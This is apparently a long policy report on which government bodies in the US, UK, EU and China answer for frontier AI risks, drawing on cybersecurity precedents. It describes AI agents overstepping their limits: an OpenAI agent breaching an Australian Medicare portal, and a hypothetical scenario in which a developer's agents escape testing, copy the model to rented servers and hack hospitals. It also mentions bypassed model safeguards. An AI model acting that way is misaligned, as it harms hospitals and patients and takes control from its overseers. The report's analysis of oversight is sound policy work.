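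OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. According to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

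The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia's security staff had led the response until then. The government later set up a taskforce and a rapid review. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company also promised money for cyber defenses and a local response task force.

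The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took roughly 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine. Better coordination inside the government could have removed only about a tenth of the delay. A legal deadline for reporting might have removed most of the 29 days. The first 54 days depended on how closely OpenAI was watching its own agents.

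### The first 72 hours

Suppose that on a Friday evening in December 2026, an American developer is testing a model it has no plans to release. The model's agents escape the test environment, copy the model to rented servers in the United States and abroad, and hack into a hospital chain to use its computers. The hospitals' records and scheduling systems begin to fail. The developer doesn't notice the escape until Saturday afternoon.

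| Hour | Decision | Legal holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the hospitals' computers offline | The hospital company |
| 3 | Open a criminal investigation | FBI |
| 6 | Send federal experts to help restore the computers | CISA, if the hospitals agree |
| 12 | Form a coordination group under PPD-41 | White House committees, or agencies that request it |
| 20 | Require the developer to tell the federal government about the escape | None; California may require a report if lives are in danger |
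| 24 | Order the developer to shut down its other copies of the model | None |
| 26 | Seize the developer's records of the test | FBI, with a judge's warrant and evidence of a crime |
| 30 | Decide whether the escaped agents are still dangerous | None; CAISI and the NSA could advise |
| 36 | Remove the model from American servers | The cloud companies; possibly the FBI, with a warrant |
| 40 | Remove the model from foreign servers | The foreign government; the president could authorize a military cyber operation |
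| 48 | Order other developers to stop similar tests | None |
| 60 | Declare a federal emergency to help the state | The president, usually at the governor's request |
| 72 | Decide whether the developer can resume testing | None; the developer decides |

The first 12 hours might go fairly well, because the attack would look like the work of an ordinary criminal gang, which hospitals, the FBI and CISA have often dealt with. The trouble would start when the developer realized what had happened. Its staff could call the FBI, CAISI, CISA or the Super Intelligence Force, which has told companies to report incidents. Whichever one they called would have to tell the others. CAISI might know the developer well but would probably never have seen this model, since the company wasn't planning to release it.

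A response is still possible where the table lists "None." The developer would almost certainly shut down its remaining copies if a senior official asked, and perhaps sooner. In July, OpenAI shut down its model-testing systems to assess the damage, without any known order. A judge might also stretch the law in an emergency. The FBI has used warrants to remove spying software from private computers, though a server rented to run a stolen model is a different kind of case.

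Voluntary cooperation would be much less reliable at hour 48. Other developers might be running similar agents in similar test environments, but they would not have had an accident. They would lose time to their rivals by stopping, and each might reasonably believe its own controls were better. The president could phone all of them, but if one refused, the others might carry on too. Officials would have little to threaten them with by Sunday evening, because the legal powers described earlier were mostly designed for other purposes.

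The most dangerous decision could come at hour 72, when the developer would want to resume testing. By then the hospitals might be working again, and the public might think the emergency was over. But the developer's engineers might have repaired the flaw that let the agents escape without finding out why the agents tried to, and another test could go wrong in a different way.

### Are the existing plans good enough?

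Some officials would object that a special plan for AI is unnecessary. A hospital without working computers needs the same help whether a criminal gang or an AI model attacked it. Doctors will treat victims of a biological attack without knowing whether a chatbot advised the attacker. Emergency planners like general-purpose plans because they can't predict every cause of a disaster, and because responders work best with people and procedures they already know. A new AI agency that joined in the middle of a cyberattack might only give responders another group to coordinate with.

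RAND's exercises partly support this argument, since players found several useful steps they could take before knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face also stopped an attack without knowing who was behind it. Cairncross has warned that detailed AI rules could be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CIO Dive.

The existing plans are probably good enough for helping victims, but they are much weaker at controlling the source of the harm. Monaco's question in 2016 came from victims who needed help, whereas a developer whose agents have escaped needs to know whom to warn. The cause can also completely change the right response, as when RAND's players had to choose between confronting China and asking for its help. A plan that begins with visible damage is little help to a company that discovers its agents have escaped but hasn't yet found any victims.

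PPD-41 could have an AI annex, much as the National Response Framework has one for radiological accidents. A whole new emergency system would be excessive. The FBI and CISA would keep their present jobs. The annex would name one office, staffed at all hours, to take warnings from developers and pass them to the other agencies. It would also name one official to advise the president on whether an escaped model was under control. Both assignments would still apply when companies released better models. The president could make them without Congress, but only Congress could require developers to call the office or could give the official the power to keep a dangerous test from restarting.

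## What does divided responsibility for cybersecurity show?

In 2022 Congress passed a law that would make companies running critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks to the federal government. In November 2026 those companies still didn't have to comply, because officials hadn't finished the rule that puts the law into effect. A law requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents could easily be delayed in the same way.

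Cybersecurity is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI. Private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure, foreign governments attack it, and many agencies share the job of protecting it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Cybersecurity* (2020) identifies 23 federal bodies with a role.

### Who can give orders to whom

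| Body | Main job | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and Cyber Command | Spy on foreign hackers and disrupt their operations | Operators of military and intelligence networks |
| FBI | Investigate attacks | Suspects and people who hold evidence, with a court's approval |
| CISA | Defend civilian agencies; help companies | Federal civilian agencies |
| NIST | Write security standards | Nobody directly, though federal agencies must follow some of its standards |
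| Agencies responsible for each industry | Help that industry protect itself | Depends on the industry |

The NSA's director also commands Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, as Asia Society notes. According to GAO, CISA's parent department can order civilian agencies to fix a dangerous flaw, and issued at least eight standing orders between 2015 and 2020, but CISA helps a company under attack only if the company asks.

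CISA is also the lead agency for eight of the sixteen industries the government considers critical. Other agencies lead for the rest, and their powers differ widely. The health department can enforce rules on protecting patients' data, and the Pentagon's contracts require contractors to report attacks. The Environmental Protection Agency mostly offers water companies guidance and training. The government's power over each industry therefore depends more on how that industry has been regulated in the past than on how many people an attack could hurt.

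The division does have advantages. The FBI has cyber squads in all 56 of its field offices, the NSA can intercept foreign hackers' communications, and the Environmental Protection Agency knows how water plants work. It would be hard to recreate all of that in one agency.

### The search for a leader

GAO first put the government's information security on its list of high-risk problems in 1997. Commissions under Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump all complained that cybersecurity lacked a leader. In May 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, but that November Congress turned an office of the Homeland Security Department into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Civilian cybersecurity now had a recognizable agency, but the agency gained little new power over companies.

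Two years later, GAO examined the White House's plan for carrying out its cyber strategy. The plan listed 191 activities but gave no goals or timelines for 46 of them and didn't identify the resources needed for 160. White House staff told GAO that the coordinator's duties had passed to one of their senior directors, but didn't describe those duties. GAO suggested that Congress create a White House leader with enough authority, "for example, over budgets and resources", to get results.

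The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to rethink the country's cyber defenses, wanted a leader too. In the letter that opens its March 2020 report, the commission warned how easy it was to get lost in "obscure government organization charts" (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). Its 82 recommendations included a stronger CISA and a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director, who would coordinate agencies without running their daily operations. The commission also wanted Congress to create committees dedicated to cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission*.

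Senator Angus King, one of the chairmen, told Federal News Network, "We want to be the 9/11 Commission without 9/11." He meant that Congress should reform the system before a catastrophe, and in part it did. Both houses had passed the defense bill that created the director by December 11, 2020, two days before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack. The bill became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto.

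But Congress left out the parts that would have taken power from someone. It did not create the new committees, which would have taken some jurisdiction from existing ones. The director can review agencies' cyber spending plans and give advice, but can't move money. That is weaker than the drug policy director's power to refuse to certify a budget. GAO still marked its suggestion as implemented.

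### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds that large organizations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

No agency raised the alarm for roughly nine months. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the hack after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. FireEye told the government, although no general law required it to.

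The Hill's *Government watchdog finds federal cybersecurity has ‘regressed’ in recent years* reports that GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, testified that the government would have been better prepared to detect the attack if agencies had acted on GAO's open recommendations. Dodaro had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he was probably at least partly right, because GAO had found that none of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had fully adopted safeguards against attacks through their suppliers.

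CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion the day the hack became public, but it could only advise private companies to do so. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group under PPD-41, with support from the NSA. Two months later, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, still thought the response lacked leadership. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was in charge.

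Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. In May 2021 criminals locked its business computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial paid $4.4 million. It also shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and drivers emptied gas stations across the Southeast.

Colonial called the FBI but not CISA. CISA's acting director told the Senate that his agency had heard about the attack from the FBI, and that he didn't think the company would have called CISA otherwise. The White House put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, was the agency with legal power over pipeline security.

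TSA had held that power since 2001 but relied on voluntary guidelines, and Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. Three weeks after the attack, TSA ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) lists a later version of the order among the rules in force.

The two cases exposed different weaknesses. CISA had no power to make private companies disconnect Orion. TSA had power over pipelines but no duty to use it, and it had few pipeline specialists. Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission are more like TSA, since they have some legal power over AI developers and can usually choose whether to use it.

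### A reporting law without a rule

The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline cyberattacks persuaded many lawmakers that voluntary reporting wasn't enough, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

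Congress left CISA to work out which companies and incidents the law would cover. In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that would apply to about 316,000 organizations. Many commenters wanted it to cover less and fit better with other agencies' rules. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It then planned to finish in May 2026, but a lapse in Homeland Security's funding made it cancel meetings with industry. Before the lapse, Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026) reported that only about a third of CISA's staff would keep working.

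The rule finally reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Apart from special cases such as TSA's pipeline order, companies could still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack.

Part of the difficulty is that many agencies have already written their own rules. GAO found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of these, 48 require companies to report incidents, to a total of 27 agencies. The agencies define incidents differently and set different reporting deadlines. Some companies told GAO that this reporting takes time away from dealing with the attack.

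GAO's figures somewhat overstate the overlap for any one company, because few of the rules apply to everyone. Dividing the work has still produced too many rules for some industries and too few for others. Financial companies are subject to as many as 15 incident-reporting rules, while food and agriculture has none of its own. Water isn't among the nine industries for which GAO found rules, but GAO counted only rules for private companies, and local governments run most water systems.

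The National Cyber Director is supposed to resolve this, but GAO judged progress so far limited. A forum where regulators discussed the problem has been inactive since late 2024. GAO sent the director's office questions in September 2025 and again in June 2026, but got no answers.

### What the coordinator has achieved

The first National Cyber Director, Chris Inglis, took office in mid-2021 and resigned in February 2023, a month before the White House published a new cybersecurity strategy. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the new strategy was clearer than the 2018 one about the risks and who should do what, but that it had no measures of whether the work was making anyone safer and no estimates of what the work would cost.

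The director's office said that measuring results wasn't yet realistic. GAO pointed out that the Treasury already tracked ransomware payments, which came to about $886 million in 2021, so officials could at least check whether that number was falling. The office refused to publish cost estimates because the White House budget office restricts what agencies can reveal about future spending. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether agencies had enough money to carry out the strategy. Trump replaced the strategy in March 2026, and by July the White House hadn't released an implementation plan for the new one.

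Agencies do seem to be fixing many of the cybersecurity problems that GAO finds. In 2021, about 23 percent of the cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010 were still open (750 of 3,300). By August 2025 the share was about 12 percent (515 of 4,310), according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). But these totals count a minor repair the same as a major one, and they don't show whether the director contributed to the improvement.

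### An agency can shrink without losing its duties

Although CISA has a statute, a budget and a clear mission, it lost a third of its staff, nearly 1,000 people, after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). Homeland Security reportedly moved some other employees to immigration work (Axios, *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*, 2026).

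The cuts had little to do with how well CISA protected computers. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates the agency with its first director, Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million more and up to 766 jobs.

The administration then changed course. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, promised to refill about 600 jobs at CISA and said the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". By September about 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Trump's June order on AI had also given CISA new work. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (Tews, 2026),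 doubted that the agency was hiring nearly fast enough to keep up.

An AI agency would be open to the same treatment, and the experts it lost might be hard to replace.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Cybersecurity gives some reason to expect that AI will get a federal coordinator before companies have a duty to report. Congress created the National Cyber Director without waiting for a disaster, though it did so more than two decades after GAO's first warning. It required companies to report attacks only after the ones on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. The most likely explanation is that a coordinator places no burden on companies. AI has followed the same order so far, with Clayton's task force in place and no federal duty to report.

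AI should be easier to oversee than cybersecurity in one respect, because there are few frontier developers. CISA had to write a rule for about 316,000 organizations, from hospitals to chemical plants. Six companies signed the September accord on AI, and a reporting law could start with roughly that group. One office could know all of them well, and it would have fewer existing rules to reconcile. This advantage would shrink if open-weight models caught up with the frontier, since thousands of companies could then run a dangerous model without having built it.

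The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. CISA has spent more than four and a half years on its rule, while AI companies release new models every few weeks. Congress could avoid some of the delay by putting the reporting duty and its deadline in the law and letting an agency settle the details later. It could also give an agency the power to issue urgent orders, as TSA did within three weeks of the Colonial attack. But the Commerce Department's sudden letter to Anthropic shows the risk of such power, so urgent orders should probably expire unless the agency explains them in public.

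The comparison with cybersecurity is weakest when an AI system causes the harm. CISA's approach depends on treating a hacked company as a victim. The agency offers help, can keep the company's report confidential, and uses the information to warn others. The company usually wants the attack to stop as much as CISA does. A developer whose AI agents have broken into a hospital's network also has to worry about lawsuits, so the government has more reason to check its account of what happened.

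SolarWinds was an early case of this problem because the company was both a victim and the source of the infected software. CISA could order agencies to stop using the product but had no authority over how SolarWinds made it. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company over what it had told investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025.

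## How do the UK, the EU and China assign responsibility for frontier AI?

Since August 2026, European Union officials have been able to demand access to a frontier model, test it, and tell the developer to withdraw it from the European market. No American agency has these powers. Britain has more government testers than the United States, but companies don't have to give them access to their models. China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's public release, but its main job is controlling information. None of the three has a body that passes all four tests of an owner, though the EU comes closest.

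### Britain moves its testers to the center

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On July 22, 2026, the prime minister broke up that department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government. A new AI Taskforce, supported by an adviser to the prime minister, is to lead the overall strategy. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department.

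The institute has the expertise that a body responsible for AI risk would need. It has "over a hundred" technical experts, according to Narayan (2026) in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, and they far outnumber CAISI's staff. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year. Gold found that people widely regard it as a world leader in testing AI, which several industry sources thought ironic because American companies build most of the models.

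Those companies cooperate voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before its release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

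In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). His appeal suggests that he does not have the power to stop a release.

In a speech the same day, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833. Earlier laws protecting children in the mills had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors, who could enter a mill without its owner's consent, but Britain's AI testers have no comparable right.

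### Who would lead in a British emergency?

British emergency planning gives each major risk a lead government department, which has to prepare for the risk and run the national response. Under that rule, AI should have a lead department. But the 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers facing the country, treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for continuing problems such as antibiotic resistance. The register had no emergency scenario for AI agents escaping from a developer. An AI-assisted cyberattack would fall under the plans for cyberattacks, as in the United States.

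In the July reorganization, the Cabinet Office took over the institute and the strategy, but its announcement named no lead department for an AI emergency. In October the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, were still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. It also promised to look at ways to report near misses, which most American proposals for incident reporting leave out.

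Britain does better at establishing who answers for failure. Narayan sits in the cabinet, so Parliament has an obvious minister to summon. The reorganization has complicated this a little, because the committee that examined frontier AI oversees the business department, while the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. The government published Narayan's October speech under both departments' names, so the committee can probably still get answers from the minister.

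### A cyber bill that might reach AI developers

In September 2026, UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On October 19 the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

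Accounts of the amendment differ on its scope. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a way for the government to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from happening again, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalize those that refused. A developer could come under these powers as a critical supplier to an essential service, for example if an energy company relied on its model.

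Smith opposes the clause and complains that the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny, so this may be the broadest plausible reading. Even on that reading, the power would depend on an essential service using the model, and it would be hard to apply to a model that a developer kept in-house. Three weeks after the government proposed the amendment, the Commons committee agreed its report, which still listed the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment among ten gaps in British policy. Other gaps included weak controls on models that companies use internally, no compulsory incident reporting, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

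The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants elected ministers, answerable to Parliament and advised by experts, to decide which risks are acceptable. That would let the institute keep testing without also having to weigh a company's profits against public safety. A developer may be less candid with a tester who can fine it, and the committee worried about losing the voluntary cooperation and talented staff that had made the institute's work possible.

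Britain also has limited leverage. Most leading developers are American or Chinese (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company), and they could release a model elsewhere first. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 percent must come from other laws or from commercial decisions. The stricter EU rules can therefore explain at most part of the difference.

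UK ministers had not agreed how strict the rules on AI should be. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that in October the government was struggling to decide which risks its rules should cover, while presenting itself as a world leader in regulating AI.

### What the EU AI Office can order

The AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, enforces the sections of the 2024 AI Act on "general-purpose" models, a broader category than frontier models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the office.

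Those duties began in August 2025, but for a year the office couldn't punish anyone who ignored them. Since August 2, 2026, it has had a sequence of powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out:

1. It can demand documents, including technical descriptions, summaries of training data and reports on the model.
2. If the documents aren't enough, or if the office's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.
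3. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem. In the most serious cases it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

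The office can open a formal dialogue with a developer before testing its model or requiring changes. If the developer promises to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. The promises that six companies made at the White House in September have no equivalent legal backing.

The EU would probably have handled the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model differently. After hearing that Amazon had bypassed the safeguards, the office could have demanded the evidence from Anthropic, tested the model, and decided whether to require changes. Anthropic could have challenged the decision in the EU's courts. This process would have been fairer than a letter giving 90 minutes to comply, but much slower. It would be poorly suited to an escaped model spreading by the hour.

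### What took effect in August, and what didn't

The EU kept its August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Requirements to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake took effect the same day, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules on those models. Developers of AI systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to what those systems generate.

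The main delay affects "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their rules were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes that would postpone them until as late as December 2027. It proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. The postponement has little direct effect on frontier AI, but Christoph notes that the package would also give the AI Office sole supervision of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. This would add to the workload of the Office's existing staff.

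National authorities enforce the EU's rules on most AI systems other than general-purpose models, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). General-purpose models have a single enforcer, a deliberate contrast with European privacy law, which authorities in 27 countries have enforced slowly and unevenly.

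### Is the AI Office an owner?

The AI Office passes the test of duty better than any American body, because the act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing these rules. The office's work also covers loss of control. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, requires its signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

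Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission has said they can expect more requests for information.

The office's expertise is less certain. It has 145 staff, but Soares reports that only 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team is slightly larger than all of CAISI and much smaller than the British institute. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Outside evaluators can help, but few people know how to test a frontier model, and AI companies also want to hire them.

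The office may also hesitate to use its powers. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor, the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". This is a sensible way for a small team to learn about a new industry, but campaigners fear that companies will decide in the first few months whether they need to take the office seriously. The Commission also has a conflict of its own, because it has to balance AI safety against trade with the United States. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

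The law limits the AI Office in three ways. First, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The office can still ask whether a commercial model would help someone attack a power grid. But national intelligence agencies hold the secret knowledge of how hostile states carry out such attacks, and the EU has no equivalent of the NSA to run classified tests for the office. The expertise-authority gap therefore exists in Europe too, in a milder form. The AI Office has authority over developers, while much of the relevant security expertise is in Paris, Berlin and other capitals.

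Second, the act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Signatories to the code are asked to start assessing risks during development, but a developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe has little reason to tell the Commission about it. The exemption matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence". The Commission could not yet fine anyone at the time, and it is doubtful how much of the incident its new powers would have covered.

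The third limit is geography. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in California, where an accident could still harm Europeans.

The European Commission's AI Office comes close to owning the risks from models sold in Europe. If one of them caused a disaster that a proper evaluation would have caught, the Commission could not plausibly say that the job was someone else's. The Office does not own the risks from models that stay inside American or Chinese companies.

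### China's filing system

In China, a company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers a chatbot to the public. The CAC regulates online content, data security and algorithms. Under its filing system, developers of large language models have to complete a security assessment, much of which concerns forbidden content, including political content. The rules, issued in 2023, cover services for the public in China, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file it.

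This is a power over release that neither CAISI nor the British institute has, but it grew out of censorship. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society points out. A model could avoid discussing Chinese politics and still help someone break into a hospital, as the failure of Kimi K3's safeguards suggests.

Other parts of the government have their own claims:

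- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment, including data centers, and has been gaining influence over AI.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research.
- The Ministry of Public Security deals with cybercrime and network security, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence.
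- The armed forces track commercial AI through a separate channel.

In China, Party commissions sit above the ministries and try to coordinate them. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose members include President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang works through the Central Science and Technology Commission, which coordinates major AI and chip programs. According to Asia Society, Xi has spread responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it all to one chain of command. That makes the division of responsibility look more deliberate in China than in Washington.

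### A framework and a network

China's closest equivalent to an official list of frontier risks is its AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee and the country's cyber emergency center updated it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The new version covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control, and it introduces a way of grading risks. The framework is advisory, and it doesn't make any agency responsible for stopping a model that reaches the highest grade.

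The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025, is the Chinese body that foreigners most often compare with CAISI. It is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research centers at Tsinghua University. The network itself doesn't test models, though several of its members do. The Shanghai laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers, to publish its own framework for managing frontier risks.

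Asia Society concludes that "ownership remains blurred" in China, as it does in the United States, because so many institutions can claim that AI is relevant to their work. No single Chinese body both specializes in assessing frontier models and has authority over all the areas they affect. Chinese testers don't appear to work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or to have comparable ties to the security services for secret testing.

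That judgement seems right about expertise but too strong about power. The US has no law for stopping a dangerous release, while the Chinese government already decides which AI services reach the public, and Chinese companies would find it very hard to defy an order from the party's leaders. The briefing itself predicts that warnings from the CAC would reach the top leaders quickly because of Cai's position. China mainly lacks an expert body to warn those leaders when a model becomes dangerous. Such a body may exist without outsiders knowing, since much of the security ministries' work is secret.

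In China, too, one official, Xi Jinping, is ultimately responsible for everything, but he can't follow the test results of every new model. If something went wrong, the party could punish whichever official it chose to blame, and the public couldn't find out whether that official had been responsible.

| Test | UK: AI Security Institute and Cabinet Office | EU: AI Office | China: CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
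| Duty | Test models and advise; no lead department named for escaped AI | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models sold in the EU | Control online information and data; no clear duty for other frontier risks |
| Legal power | None over developers; disputed amendment proposed in October 2026 | Documents, access, required fixes, withdrawal and fines | Clearance before a service reaches the public |
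| Expertise | Strong | Growing, with 38 people on the safety team | Mostly in laboratories and institutes outside the CAC |
| Answers for failure | AI minister, to Parliament | European Commission, to the European Parliament and courts | Party leaders, with little public scrutiny |
| Models kept in-house | Voluntary access only | Mostly outside the act | Outside the filing system |

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

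In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to start talks between their governments on AI safety. The Chinese government announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, but the American government had issued no matching statement by June.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side because the idea came out of trade negotiations. His obvious counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees those negotiations for China. Both are powerful enough to make a deal, but neither runs an organization that tests models. China's foreign ministry can represent the country in international talks but can't give orders to the CAC, the planners or the armed forces.

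The two countries' expert bodies aren't natural counterparts either. CAISI is part of the US government, while CnAISDA's leading figures have influence in Beijing but no authority to negotiate. The CAC has authority, but American officials would be uneasy about sharing test methods with a regulator so close to the propaganda system. CAISI is also an awkward partner for the Chinese because it publishes critical assessments of Chinese models. American officials have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

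The United States and China held earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The talks ended when Biden left office. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the lack of technical institutions behind the talks. The change of president alone may explain it, though a working relationship between the two countries' engineers might have been easier to maintain.

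The US and China would still mistrust each other even if their institutions were better matched. Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it. In Washington, that can sound like a request for American technology. Cyberattacks are an especially sensitive subject, because explaining how to test a model for hacking may reveal how a government's own hackers work. Nuclear and biological weapons could be easier to start with, since neither government wants terrorists to learn from a chatbot how to make them. The Energy Department has already developed ways to detect dangerous nuclear questions, and these don't require handing over a model.

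Britain might be able to help. Its institute keeps the country in touch with both the United States and China, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026). Britain will also chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Commons committee wants it to use that year to secure a global convention on AI safety. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so Beijing may not see British testers as neutral.

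Suppose the US and China agreed to warn each other about escaped AI systems. A laboratory in Shanghai then loses control of a group of agents, which copy themselves to rented servers in Virginia. American officials would need to know what the agents can do, how to recognize them, and whether the laboratory has stopped the original copies. They might call China's foreign ministry, which would have to find out from the CAC, the police or the laboratory. If the agents had escaped from a company in California instead, Chinese officials would have to choose between the Treasury, CAISI and Clayton's task force, none of which can make the company answer their questions.

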